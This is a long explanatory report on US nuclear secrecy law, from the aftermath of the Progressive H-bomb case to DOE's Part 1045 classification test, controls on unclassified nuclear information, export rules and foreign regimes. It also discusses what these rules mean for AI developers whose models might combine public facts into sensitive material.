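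The comparison with troop movements can be disputed. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart had asked for proof that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A foreign government that read Morland's article would have needed a large industry, many skilled people and probably years of work before it could threaten anyone. Warren wrote only that the article "could possibly" help such a government. But a court that waited until the harm was immediate would be too late to prevent it.

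Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the committee reprinted with its report, criticized the law itself. She thought Congress had probably been thinking of government information, even though the definition of RD was broad enough to cover private ideas. She argued that if the Act did cover private ideas, it was almost certainly unconstitutional, because it restricted harmless information along with dangerous information. But she rejected the magazine's argument that a ban on "communicating" RD doesn't apply to publishing it.

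### How the case collapsed

*The Progressive* appealed, but the court of appeals would not speed up the case. In July the Supreme Court also declined to order a faster hearing, because the magazine had caused delays. The court of appeals heard arguments on September 13.

By then the case was almost moot. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, believed that DOE had let leading government scientists publish the same ideas for years and was now holding private citizens to a different standard. On August 27 he sent an 18-page letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers. It disclosed much the same RD as Morland's article. DOE classified the letter and tried to warn everyone who had received it. On September 15 the government got an order to stop *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from printing it. The next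 day *The Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper that was not on the government's list of recipients, published the letter.

On September 17 the Justice Department asked the courts to drop both orders because the information was already public, so the court of appeals never ruled on Warren's preliminary injunction. Lawyers can still cite his opinion in later cases, but no other judge has to follow it.

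By trying to suppress the article, the government had also shown the world that it contained important information. DOE's normal policy was not to comment on such publications. In court, however, Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore that Morland had the basic principles of the weapon generally right, and a DOE consultant swore that the article went far beyond anything previously published. Weapons scientists at two government laboratories complained that these statements were a serious breach of security. The government could not easily have avoided making such statements, since it had to convince a judge that the article was dangerous, but it could have kept them sealed, as it did with many others.

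Some of DOE's other decisions are harder to defend. In April 1979, four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn asking Congress to investigate the release of classified information in the case. DOE classified their letter and kept it classified until the day before a congressional hearing in March 1980, although a national publication had already printed it in full. McCloskey also described the case of Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student whose paper DOE classified in 1978. Rotow had based it on a document from the public library at Los Alamos.

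In September 1980 the two sides agreed to a settlement that released about 95 percent of the sealed court papers. The Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone. The magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000, and Warren refused to erase his orders from the record.

### Why the House committee reached no conclusion

The House Committee on Government Operations held hearings in 1980 on whether the government could classify private ideas, but reached no conclusion. DOE and the Justice Department had refused to discuss the *Progressive* case while it was open, and the court papers released by the settlement did not reach the committee before its deadline. The committee therefore published its evidence in December, with its "judgments and recommendations reserved", and promised a second report.

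DOE officials acknowledged in their testimony that the law did not forbid private citizens to possess RD. It also did not require people who had never had access to government secrets to submit their writing for review before publishing it. A private researcher who suspected that they had written something secret could therefore legally keep it without asking anyone about it, and took a risk only by sharing it.

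DOE considered the law a success because judges in Wisconsin and California had granted the orders it wanted. McCloskey replied that the information had come out anyway and nobody had been punished. The government had shown that it could quickly stop a publisher it knew about, but that was of little use once several people could reconstruct the same material and send it to anyone.

McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, DOE's deputy general counsel, whether the threat of using the law was now a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi answered that this "may very well be true in this case as in other cases." The FBI and the Justice Department saw little hope of convicting a private citizen, because prosecutors would have to prove the person's state of mind to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. McCloskey thought the threat most affected scientists who worked for the government. They could be fined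 for knowingly passing RD to someone without authorization, whatever their motives, and an investigation alone could ruin their reputations.

McCloskey introduced a bill to remove lawfully published information, and anything derived from it, from the definition of RD. It would also have protected private citizens from punishment unless they specifically intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Congress made neither change, and "reason to believe" is still in the law.

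## 1993 to 2026: who decides in the United States, and by what test

Congress did not change the Atomic Energy Act's rules on private information after the *Progressive* case, so the next limits on nuclear secrecy came from the Department of Energy (DOE). In 1997 DOE issued a regulation specifying which officials can declare nuclear information secret and what they must consider first. The current version, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, is in the Code of Federal Regulations and is usually called Part 1045. It applies to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data (RD), with no stated exception for people who have never worked for the government.

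### The openness drive and the reaction

On December 7, 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary revealed that the United States had carried out 204 unannounced nuclear tests. She also published figures on plutonium production and promised that DOE would keep fewer secrets. The Cold War was over, and people living near the weapons plants wanted to know what the plants had released into the air and water. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most of their records automatically once they were 25 years old. The order covered national security information (NSI) but not RD, which has no expiry date.

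DOE published the first version of Part 1045 on December 31, 1997. According to the Department of Energy (2018), the rule included requirements intended to make classification more transparent and officials more accountable. Members of the public could complain about classification policy and propose that DOE release particular information. The rule also listed the criteria for deciding what is RD and the purposes for which officials may not classify information.

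Reviewers at other agencies were opening old files in bulk under Clinton's order, and they did not always recognize RD. In response, Congress passed Public Law 105-261 in 1998, which requires agencies to check historical records page by page unless a set of files is "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets. That law did not cover records that agencies had already reviewed, so Congress passed another the next year to include them, as the Department of Energy explains in its booklet of RD indicators. Page-by-page review slowed the release of old documents, but neither law changed what counts as RD.

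DOE rewrote Part 1045 in 2018. Most of the changes revised wording, section numbers and office titles, or added rules for information about foreign nuclear programs. DOE also dropped an annual report because it had received only one request for it since 1997, and deleted from the rule the Openness Advisory Panel, which had not existed since the Secretary of Energy abolished its parent board in 2006. The criteria and the list of forbidden purposes moved to new sections, but the test that officials use today is essentially the one from 1997. It may matter more that DOE no longer has to write a separate justification when it departs from the rule's presumptions about what is secret. DOE argued that the responsible official would justify any exception while applying the criteria, but the rule does not require that official to publish the reasons.

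DOE planned an amendment to Part 1045 for July 2026 and then withdrew it. The amendment would have given the rule an expiry date, but it would not have changed the test either.

The plan still matters because DOE could adopt it later. If Part 1045 expired, the officials who classify RD would have fewer limits, because the Act contains neither the criteria nor the list of forbidden purposes. DOE exempted some nuclear safety rules from the plan, partly because it needs them to carry out its legal duties, but it did not exempt Part 1045. Several states objected to the plan in a joint letter published by the California Attorney General (2026).

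### Which official decides what

Part 1045 divides the decisions among several officials, and most of them can't act alone.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether new information is RD | Director of DOE's Office of Classification |
| Whether privately generated information is RD | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy |
| Whether DOE can declassify RD | Director of DOE's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security |
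| Whether information moves between RD and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD), and whether FRD can be declassified | The same DOE safety and security director, jointly with the Department of Defense |
| Whether information on foreign nuclear programs moves in or out of RD | The same DOE safety and security director, jointly with the Director of National Intelligence |
| What the classification guides say about programs that DOE and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both oversee | DOE and the NRC jointly |
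| Whether a document contains RD or FRD | A derivative classifier, using a guide or a marked source document |

DOE's Office of Classification decides what becomes RD, and the safety and security office decides what stops being RD, using the same criteria. The classification director also sets the level of secrecy. The director can classify a new discovery in a subject that DOE has declassified, unless the information has spread widely in the open literature. A company working in a declassified field therefore can't assume it will be free to publish everything it discovers there.

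The Department of Defense has to agree before FRD changes category or becomes public, because the information is about how the military stores and uses its weapons. The Director of National Intelligence has to agree before information on foreign programs, other than the British and Canadian ones, moves in or out of RD. DOE can declassify that foreign information without the Director's agreement, and the information also loses its protection when DOE declassifies the comparable American data.

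No agency outside DOE, including the NRC, can decide that a new fact is RD. The NRC does help write guides, and it must make sure that trained classifiers review any RD in documents from the facilities it licenses.

Every agency with access to RD must appoint at least one official to run its program and answer classifiers' questions. Classifiers need new training every two years. A private company working for the government can have its own employees serve as classifiers if the agency designates them in writing, but they only apply classification guides.

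People with access who think something is wrongly classified are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and the agency receiving the challenge has 60 days to give a first response. Challengers can then appeal to the classification director and finally to the safety and security director. If an agency refuses a request to declassify an NSI document, the requester can appeal to a panel of several agencies. That panel has no authority over RD, so DOE makes the final decision within the executive branch on its own nuclear secrets.

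Members of the public can't bring a formal challenge, but they can write to DOE to propose declassifying something. They can also ask questions about the rules of the classification director, who is supposed to try to answer within 60 days.

### The test for new information

The definition of RD covers nearly everything about weapons, special nuclear material and nuclear energy, so a test based only on the definition would classify far too much. Section 1045.70 therefore lets officials classify information only if they also reasonably expect that a leak would cause "undue risk" to national defense and security. This is a higher standard than Judge Warren's in the *Progressive* case, where it was enough that the article "could possibly" help another country.

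Before classifying anything, the director must check that the reason is not one the rule prohibits. Officials may not classify information to hide crimes, inefficiency or mistakes, to avoid embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not use classification to withhold information that doesn't need protection or that is "solely" about the environment or the health and safety of workers and the public. That last prohibition addresses one of the main complaints of the early 1990s, but it doesn't cover production details, which a report on a leak at a weapons plant could also contain.

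The director then looks at two lists of subjects. DOE presumes that information on one list is RD and information on the other is unclassified. Many entries cover different parts of the same subject, as the examples in this table show.

| Subject | Presumed RD | Presumed unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Detailed designs, even of retired weapons | Generic effects of nuclear weapons |
| Military use and tests | Specific deployments, yields and capabilities | Times, places and approximate yields of US tests |
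| Nuclear materials | Details of the critical steps in production | General descriptions of the processes and how they work in theory |
| Reactors | Features that only military reactors need | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except uranium enrichment |
| Science | Properties of materials in nuclear explosions, if mainly useful for weapons | Basic science, including physics, chemistry and mathematics |

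For most of these subjects, whether information is classified depends on how detailed it is. An encyclopedia can explain the theory behind a uranium enrichment plant, but engineering details of the plant's most important parts are probably RD. The presumptions are only starting points. Under the rule, the presence of existing information on a list does not settle whether new information in the same area is classified.

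Finally, the director has to evaluate seven criteria. Four of them are about harm: whether publication would

- help someone develop countermeasures or otherwise endanger a US weapon
- hinder nonproliferation by significantly helping possible adversaries to get or improve nuclear weapons
- help terrorists
- damage foreign relations.

The other three can favor release. The director must consider whether knowledgeable people already know the information or could easily see it for themselves, in which case classifying it would make the classification system less credible. The director must also consider whether publication might benefit the public, through education, debate or economic growth, and whether it might help the government by making a program cheaper or more popular.

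The rule assigns no weights to these criteria, so two competent directors could disagree about the same fact. The wording offers some guidance. For example, information must help a possible adversary "significantly" to count against publication, but the rule has no such qualifier for terrorists. An official could reasonably conclude that a small amount of help to a terrorist matters more than the same help to a government with its own physicists.

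If the director still has "significant doubt" about the need to classify the information after considering all this, the director can't classify it. This reverses the 1946 Act, which kept data secret unless the government was satisfied that publishing them would do no harm. But this test applies only to the first decision to classify something. The rule doesn't require DOE to release an old secret when it has similar doubts, although it does require DOE to review its classification guides at least every five years and declassify anything that no longer meets the standard.

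### Privately generated information

Under section 1045.90, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can use this test to classify a private inventor's work. They can't delegate the decision, even to the director of the Office of Classification. DOE then has to announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The notice doesn't have to give any details, and it must protect the private party's interests as well as national security.

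This seems to conflict with the rule's definition of an "initial determination", under which new information that fits the definition of RD is presumed classified until the director reviews it. If that includes private work, an inventor's idea is treated as classified from the start, and the director's review is supposed to settle its status. But the director has no power to classify private information, so the presumption could last until the Secretary acts, and the Secretary has no deadline.

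The rule can also be read to mean that private information is not RD until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs a decision. The statement that DOE "may classify" such information fits this reading better, because reserving the decision for two people would have little point if the information were already classified. But the Act defines RD as "all data" on its subjects, and a DOE regulation can't narrow a law passed by Congress. An inventor who relied on this reading might have a good argument in court but would be taking a risk by publishing.

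Review before publication raises a similar problem. Section 1045.125 requires "any person" who wants to make public material that may contain RD to have DOE review it first. Taken literally, this includes a private researcher with no clearance, but DOE officials told Congress in 1980 that the law did not require people without access to government secrets to submit their writing. Part 1045's civil and criminal penalties are for misclassifying information. Other violations bring administrative sanctions, such as suspension or dismissal, which have little effect on someone who doesn't work for the government or a contractor. The more serious legal risk for an outsider comes from the Atomic Energy Act's penalties for disclosing RD.

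The rule also doesn't address what happens when a private person works out a fact that is already in a classification guide. DOE could argue that the existing classification applies, since the fact is not new to the government and may not need an initial determination. The person could reply that they generated the information privately, without access to the guide, and that only the Secretary can classify private work. The same question comes up when a language model produces such a fact.

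#### SILEX

The best-known use of DOE's power over private information involved SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems developed it, and in 1996 the American enrichment company USEC obtained the rights to use it for uranium. In June 2001 DOE announced in the *Federal Register* that certain privately generated information about the process was RD.

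The government has one of its strongest cases for secrecy in enrichment, because a new process could make weapons material easier to produce. Part 1045 presumes that civilian fuel-cycle information is unclassified, but it excludes enrichment technology from that presumption. The decision did not take the technology away from its owners. In 2012 the NRC licensed a private company to build a plant that would use the process, although the company did not build it at the planned site.

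The SILEX case suggests that in practice DOE formally decides whether private information is classified and doesn't rely only on the presumption. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the owner objected. The companies had good reasons to cooperate, because the United States and Australia had already signed an agreement about the technology and the companies needed government approval to develop and sell it. No court had to decide whether DOE could classify their work against their will.

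### Collections of public facts

The rules on association and compilation let officials classify a combination of unclassified facts, so the rules matter to anyone who summarizes large amounts of public material. For example, suppose one unclassified document gives a project's code name and another says that a laboratory is working on a certain weapon. Under the rule on association, a derivative classifier could classify a sentence that links the code name to the weapon.

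A compilation must add "sufficient value" to justify secrecy, but the rule doesn't define how much is sufficient. Derivative classifiers can't decide this without a guide. That restriction is sensible because almost any good reference work is more useful than its separate sources, so classifiers relying on their own judgment could classify a great deal of public information.

Documents that are classified by compilation never have separate markings on each paragraph, because no paragraph is classified on its own. They are hard to edit for release because removing one page may not make the rest safe, and someone who has only the finished document can't tell which parts made the compilation classified.

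The rules are less clear about who decides if a private person makes the compilation. The compilation section names the director, while section 1045.90 reserves decisions about private information for the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. If the extra value of a compilation counts as new information, the more natural reading is that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has to decide. Otherwise the director could classify a private person's work by calling it a compilation, which would largely defeat the purpose of section 1045.90.

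### The "no comment" rule

Publishing RD without permission does not declassify it. If a leak is authoritative or credible enough, DOE will consider declassifying the information, but until it does so, the information remains RD however widely it has been published. The 2018 rewrite replaced "public domain" with "open literature" in this part of the rule, which avoids suggesting that published information is free for everyone to use.

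Section 1045.65, the "no comment" rule, forbids people with access to RD from confirming or adding to published information that they think is RD. Someone with a clearance who copies such information into a new document must have the document reviewed, even if the source was a newspaper. DOE's policy is meant to prevent what happened in the *Progressive* case, when government officials publicly confirmed in sworn statements that Morland had the basic principles right.

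The rule creates a problem for outsiders who want to be careful. A cleared expert can't tell them that a frightening document is nonsense, because if experts corrected false claims and stayed silent about true ones, their silence would reveal which claims were true. Because the rule covers true and false claims alike, an expert's refusal to comment is not evidence that a document is accurate. Outsiders therefore have to either ask DOE for an official review or decide on their own.

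### DOE's booklet of warning signs

The rule relies on people noticing that a document might contain RD and sending it to someone who can decide. DOE's booklet of RD indicators, last updated in May 2026, lists nuclear sites, organizations, contractors and key words, and gives the context in which each word matters.

Many of the words on the list are ordinary, such as "barrier", "coupling", "custody", "deployment" and "event". "Barrier" is a reason to refer a document to DOE if the document is about uranium production, but not if it is about fences. A program that searched only for the words would flag a great many harmless documents, so readers also have to understand the context.

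The Department of Energy (DOE) prefers too many referrals to too few. It tells reviewers that there is "no penalty" for referring a document that turns out to contain no RD or FRD. It blames many past errors on reviewers who saw a key word in the right context but wrongly decided that it wasn't sensitive. There is so much public writing about nuclear weapons that people easily become careless, and in its training DOE tries to convince reviewers from other agencies not to make these judgments themselves.

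A reviewer who is unsure about a document should refer it, but a director who has significant doubt about new information must leave it unclassified. This makes sense as long as someone with the necessary authority and knowledge makes the final decision. A company that copied only the first step, by blocking everything that contained a suspicious word, would never correct its false alarms.

The booklet is also a poor guide for companies because DOE wrote it mainly for people who produce or review classified government documents and already know that their files are sensitive. Most internet text that mentions fission or enrichment is schoolwork, journalism or ordinary engineering, so the same key words would be much weaker evidence of sensitive content there.

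### Three harmless cases

#### A physics constant

A textbook author wants to print the half-life of uranium-235, about 700 million years. Nobody could reasonably expect the number to cause undue risk, though a very broad reading of the definition of RD might cover it because uranium-235 can fuel a weapon. The half-life is basic physics, which DOE presumes to be unclassified, and every nuclear physicist knows it or can look it up. The criterion about widely known information is meant to prevent the classification of such facts, because classifying them would make the system look ridiculous.

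The author can print the number without asking anyone. A government document that used the same number in a weapons calculation might still be classified because of the rest of the calculation. An AI company that blocked every mention of uranium would therefore be hiding information that no official has reason to protect.

#### A start-up's enrichment process

Suppose a start-up with no government contract or access permit invents a new way to enrich uranium for power plants. The invention clearly fits the definition of RD because enriched uranium is special nuclear material. The company's peaceful purpose doesn't change that. A general description of the process would probably be unclassified, but DOE would presume that the details of its critical steps are RD.

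The criteria conflict because a cheaper process could help the economy but could also significantly help another country make weapons material. The start-up can't argue that the process is already widely known, because it is new. It would have a better argument if DOE seemed to be classifying the process to protect an established company from competition, which the rule forbids. If the process works, DOE would probably classify the important details and leave the general idea public, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could make that decision.

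The start-up's proposal to declassify information must describe that information, but the rule requires secure submission only from people with access to RD. An inventor without that access could follow the rule and still put the most sensitive details in an ordinary letter. It would be safer to ask the Office of Classification how to submit the details before writing them down for anyone outside the company.

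#### A synthesis of public sources

A historian without a clearance collects the dates, places and approximate yields of US nuclear tests from newspapers and official reports and puts them in one table. There is no good case for classifying the table, although as a large collection of similar facts it could in theory be a compilation. DOE presumes that all of these facts are unclassified and has published a list of US tests itself. The table adds nothing that would help an adversary, and it could be useful to students and to people who lived near the test sites.

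The answer could change if the historian used the same method to find where the United States once stored nuclear weapons abroad. DOE's booklet treats past and present weapon locations as potentially sensitive, and a complete list might reveal more than any of the local newspaper stories it came from. Some of the locations could already be classified as FRD, even though the historian found them in a public library. The historian would have no way to know which ones, and a former weapons officer who still had access to the information could not tell them.

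## 1978 to 2026: controls on unclassified nuclear information, and rules in other countries

Most nuclear documents that companies handle are unclassified, but the law still restricts many of them. Governments tightened these restrictions after 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1978 a group of exporting countries published common rules for nuclear trade, and Congress passed a law on American nuclear exports. Congress protected details of plant security in 1980 and sensitive details of government nuclear facilities in 1981.

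| Information | Who designates it | Who may see it | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information (SGI) | An authorized person, often at the plant | People who need it and pass an FBI records check and a background check | $372,240 per violation, per day |
| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) | Officials whom the Department of Energy (DOE) has authorized | People who need it for their official work | $337,966 per violation |
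| Proprietary filings | The company asks and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides | NRC staff, and outsiders bound by a confidentiality agreement or order | None specific to these filings, but the owner can sue under trade secrets law |
| Export-controlled nuclear technology | Nobody; the exporter has to apply the rules | Americans, permanent residents and authorized foreigners | $127,973 per violation, per day |

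The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not change its maximum fine for 2026. The figures for UCNI and exports are for 2025 and come from the Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024). They should still apply, because the White House canceled the 2026 adjustments across the government, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Enforcement Bureau Affirms Cancellation of Adjustments of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* (2026).

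### Safeguards Information

An NRC notice in the Federal Register (2005) describes SGI as unclassified information that people must handle more like classified information. The main rule, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, covers security plans, alarm layouts, guards' patrol schedules, shipment times and weaknesses a plant has not yet fixed. It also covers engineering and safety analyses whose release could significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage. An engineer who writes about reactor safety can therefore produce SGI without working on security.

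The first page of an SGI document must name the authorized person who decided that it contains SGI. That person can be a company employee. But the duty to protect SGI doesn't depend on this marking. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.21 Protection of Safeguards Information*, that duty applies to every license holder, applicant "or other person who produces, receives, or acquires" SGI.

This wording comes close to the born-secret doctrine, because it includes people who produce the information themselves. However, drawings of a security system and alarm layouts count as SGI only if they show things the public can't easily see, so a photograph of a fence from a public road is probably not SGI. It is less clear what the NRC could do about an outsider who worked out a plant's hidden weaknesses from public documents.

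Computers that process SGI must be cut off from any network that unauthorized people can use. Their storage media must be locked away after use, and a computer cannot return to ordinary work until all recoverable SGI has been removed. Ordinary cloud services, including online AI tools, do not meet these conditions. The NRC can approve other systems, but a company must get that approval before using them.

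A 2005 law let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) require fingerprints from more of the people who wanted access to Safeguards Information (SGI). In 2008 the NRC added a category called "modified handling", which it uses for some less sensitive facilities. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would change SGI handling again as part of a larger revision of plant security. The agency expects the whole package to save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for industry. It extended the comment period in July.

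### The documents that disappeared after September 2001

The NRC used to publish a great deal about the plants it regulated. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it worried that terrorists could use this information to choose targets. It took its whole website offline in October 2001 and restored it in stages, without many of the documents. In October 2004 it closed its online document library for another security review, after journalists found sensitive details about places that held radioactive material.

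Most of the withdrawn documents were neither classified nor SGI. The NRC developed a separate label, Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information, for material it wanted to withhold for security, privacy or business reasons. Withdrawing a document does not make it illegal to keep existing copies, so a collection of web pages from before 2001 may contain material the NRC would not publish today.

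The withdrawals also hid a serious accident. Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, makes fuel for Navy reactors. The NRC withheld nearly everything about the plant under a 2004 policy. In March 2006, about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there and could have started a chain reaction. The public learned of it only in 2007, when the NRC reported it to Congress. The agency then reviewed more than 1,700 documents it had removed from public view. DOE's rule against using classification to hide mistakes did not apply, because the documents were unclassified.

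### UCNI and company secrets

The DOE regulation, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, limits UCNI to design and security details in "unclassified Government information". A private company that designs its own reactor is therefore not creating UCNI, although a contractor at a weapons plant may be. Before designating information as UCNI, DOE must have reason to expect that a leak would significantly increase the risk of theft, sabotage or illegal weapons production.

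The computer rules for UCNI are looser than those for SGI. Under a Code of Federal Regulations (2012) provision, DOE allows any system that meets the government's general security guidance or is approved for classified work. The fines can apply to anyone who breaks a UCNI security requirement, not just DOE employees, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Violations* (2024).

Company secrets are different because the owner decides whether to ask for protection. An applicant for a reactor license must send the NRC details that competitors would want, and can ask the agency to leave them out of the public version. The NRC can refuse. Even when it agrees that the details are confidential, it must weigh the company's interest against the public's right to understand a licensing decision.

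In November 2025 the NRC removed one factor from this decision: whether publication would probably cause "substantial harm" to the company's competitive position. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar test under the Freedom of Information Act in 2019. But according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), companies must still describe the harm they expect, and the NRC still considers competitive harm when it weighs the public interest.

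NRC employees who leak trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year and lose their jobs. A company that misuses another firm's trade secrets faces a lawsuit from that firm.

### Exports of nuclear technology

The Atomic Energy Act forbids people under US jurisdiction to help produce special nuclear material abroad, even indirectly, unless the Secretary of Energy authorizes it. DOE applies this ban to technology through its Part 810 regulation. The State Department must agree to an authorization, and DOE also consults the Department of Defense, the Commerce Department and the NRC, according to DOE's *Part 810 Conference* page. The NRC separately licenses exports of nuclear equipment and materials, and the Commerce Department controls goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

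Part 810 covers ordinary power reactors because their spent fuel contains plutonium, as the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains. The regulation covers the reactor and its cooling system but not the turbines that generate the electricity. It also does not cover uranium mining or fusion reactors. In the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016), "technology" includes technical data, training, consulting and the use of computer codes.

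The Secretary has given companies advance permission to export most of this technology to certain countries. Thailand joined that list in April 2026, bringing it to 51 destinations, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026). Companies still have to report these exports. They need individual approval to export to anywhere not on the list, and for enrichment, fuel reprocessing and heavy water production they need it for every country, including Britain and France.

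A company has to compare its technology with the regulation to find out whether Part 810 applies, because nobody marks documents as covered by it. If the company is unsure, it can ask DOE for help. DOE normally replies within 30 days, but it is bound only by a written interpretation from its general counsel or one that the Secretary has authorized in writing.

Public information and basic research that the researchers intend to publish are exempt. But DOE warns that an interpretation of public information may still be controlled if the interpretation itself is not public. For example, a consultant might use published NRC reports to write a private analysis of a reactor for a foreign customer. The consultant could share the reports freely but might need authorization to share the analysis. The same could apply if an AI model wrote the analysis.

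#### Why access can count as an export

Under Part 810, a company that discloses technology to a foreign national is exporting it, even inside the United States. DOE gives the example of showing reactor technology to a Chinese citizen in the United States, which it treats as an export to China. The rule exists because people can take what they learn back to their home countries. It does not apply to permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum, because DOE does not count them as foreign nationals. If someone has two foreign citizenships, DOE considers both.

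Part 810 applies when a foreigner's job comes with "physical or electronic access" to information on reactor design or operation. A company can therefore violate it by keeping such information on a shared drive the employee can open, even if it never meant to send the employee anything. Employing a foreigner is not in itself an export, and a power company can hire one to work on transmission lines, which are outside Part 810. At US plants, foreigners whom the operator has cleared to move around unescorted can get access under a general authorization, whose conditions include a confidentiality agreement and a report to DOE.

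Part 810 covers electronic transfers, so uploading controlled technology to a data center abroad can be an export. Storing it on a server in the United States can also be an export if an administrator in another country can open the files. The Commerce Department exempts some data that stay encrypted from sender to recipient, but a company should not assume that DOE does the same. The company needs to know where a cloud provider stores the data and who can read them.

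A company that finds a violation should report it to DOE within 30 days, which may reduce the fine. A deliberate violation can be a crime. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 810.15 Violations* (2024) lists prison terms of up to ten years, or life if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. In 2017 a court sentenced the engineer Szuhsiung Ho to two years in prison for recruiting American experts to help a Chinese state nuclear company without authorization. DOE's weapons and nonproliferation agency later published reminders for people who had left the industry, which Morgan Lewis' *National Nuclear Security Agency Releases Part 810* (2018) describes as a direct response to recent criminal cases.

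#### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Many other exporting countries have similar controls because they follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group began meeting in 1975, published its first guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 member governments, including the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. Members agree to attach conditions, such as international inspections, to exports of listed nuclear equipment and materials. They also control the technology for making or using those items, except for basic scientific research and information in the public domain.

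The guidelines are not a treaty, and the group can't license an export or fine a company. Each government writes its own law and makes its own decisions, so a company that wants to send the same reactor design from offices in two member countries may need two licenses and could get different answers.

### Britain

Britain classifies weapons information mainly by how much damage a leak would do, and has no born-secret category like Restricted Data (RD). The Ministry of Defence makes that judgment. For civilian plants, the Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes a policy on how companies should classify and mark "sensitive nuclear information", such as details of plant security and enrichment technology. The companies apply the policy to their own documents and must protect the marked ones to the regulator's standards. Their contractors have similar duties.

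British law can still punish people who publish information they worked out for themselves. Under a 2001 act, anyone who discloses information, classified or not, that might harm the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material can go to prison for up to seven years if they intended the harm or were reckless about it. The National Security Act 2023 protects information that the government restricts or could reasonably be expected to restrict, but the offense also requires a link to a foreign power. A British AI company could therefore break the law by publishing information that the government has not classified.

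The Ministry of Defence also holds American secrets. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had ended most wartime cooperation with Britain, but in 1958 Congress changed the law to allow exchanges with allies that had made substantial progress on their own weapons. Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July. It lets them share classified information on weapon design and submarine reactors, but each must protect what it receives and get permission before passing it to other countries. The parts that allow some of these transfers expired every few years until the two governments made them permanent in 2024. Britain has no born-secret rule, but under this agreement it can't release American weapons information on its own authority.

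### France and Euratom

In France, information becomes a national defense secret when an authority classifies it. The prime minister sets the general rules and ministers decide what to classify in their own areas, so different ministries classify information about warheads and about the security of civilian nuclear material. An official or contractor who leaks a secret can get up to seven years in prison and a fine of €100,000. For other people the maximum is five years and €75,000.

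France has one nuclear rule that resembles the American one. Most French state archives eventually open to the public, but a 2008 law permanently closes those that could help someone design, make, use or locate weapons of mass destruction. The law covers only public archives, not private researchers' work, so it is much narrower than the definition of RD.

France also belongs to Euratom, the European atomic energy community that six countries founded in 1957. Euratom has its own secrecy system for information from its research program that could harm a member's defense interests if disclosed. The European Commission gives the information a provisional grade and tells the member states. Each can ask for a stricter grade, and the strictest request applies. This protects a country from being outvoted on its own security, but it also lets one cautious government restrict information that all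 the others would release. Members also tell the Commission about certain nuclear patent applications and the secrecy they require. The system does not give Euratom control over French weapons information.

### Russia and China

Under Russia's 1993 law on state secrets, information becomes classified only when an official classifies it, using lists that the president approves. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, is one of the bodies that can classify information. The law explicitly allows the state to classify information that belongs to a company or a citizen. American lawyers have argued since 1947 about whether their own government can do this. The Russian state has to compensate the owner, who can challenge the decision in court.

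The law can work differently in practice, as it did for Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer who helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write a report on radioactive waste and accidents in Russia's Northern Fleet. The security service arrested him for treason in February 1996, although he said the material came from open sources. Prosecutors relied on secret military decrees that he could not have read. A court in St. Petersburg acquitted him in December 1999, after almost four years of prosecution, including ten months in jail. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict the next year.

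China's law on state secrets, last revised in 2024, has three levels of secrecy. Government bodies and other organizations classify information using lists that the national secrecy agency draws up with the central authorities for each field. If an organization isn't sure whether something is secret, the national or provincial secrecy agency decides. The detailed lists for nuclear weapons are not public, so outsiders can't say with much confidence how officials would treat a private developer's discovery. China's export law is clearer. It covers Chinese companies and citizens who give controlled technology to foreigners, which can include a transfer within China.

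### International guidance, and models that cross borders

No international body decides which nuclear information is secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs and advises governments, published a non-binding guide, *Security of Nuclear Information*, in 2015. It recommends that each country pass laws, choose an authority to set the rules and give staff written guidance on recognizing sensitive information. It covers unauthorized changes and destruction as well as leaks, because someone who altered a plant's security records could do as much damage as someone who stole them. A treaty amendment that took effect in 2016 includes a principle on keeping information about physical protection confidential, but leaves the details to each government.

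These differences matter when a company offers the same AI model in several countries. Suppose a developer in Paris trains a model on public text, and the model combines facts from it into an answer that fits the American definition of RD. If no French authority has classified that information, the answer is not a defense secret in France. An American official could still consider it RD when the model gives it to a user in Chicago. Even if the French developer never visits the United States, its American employees, customers and cloud providers would have to take that risk seriously.

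A developer that hosts its own model can block some answers in one country and allow them in another, but people can copy an open-weight model to a country with different rules. The US government could act against people and companies under its jurisdiction, but it could not make France treat the model as secret.

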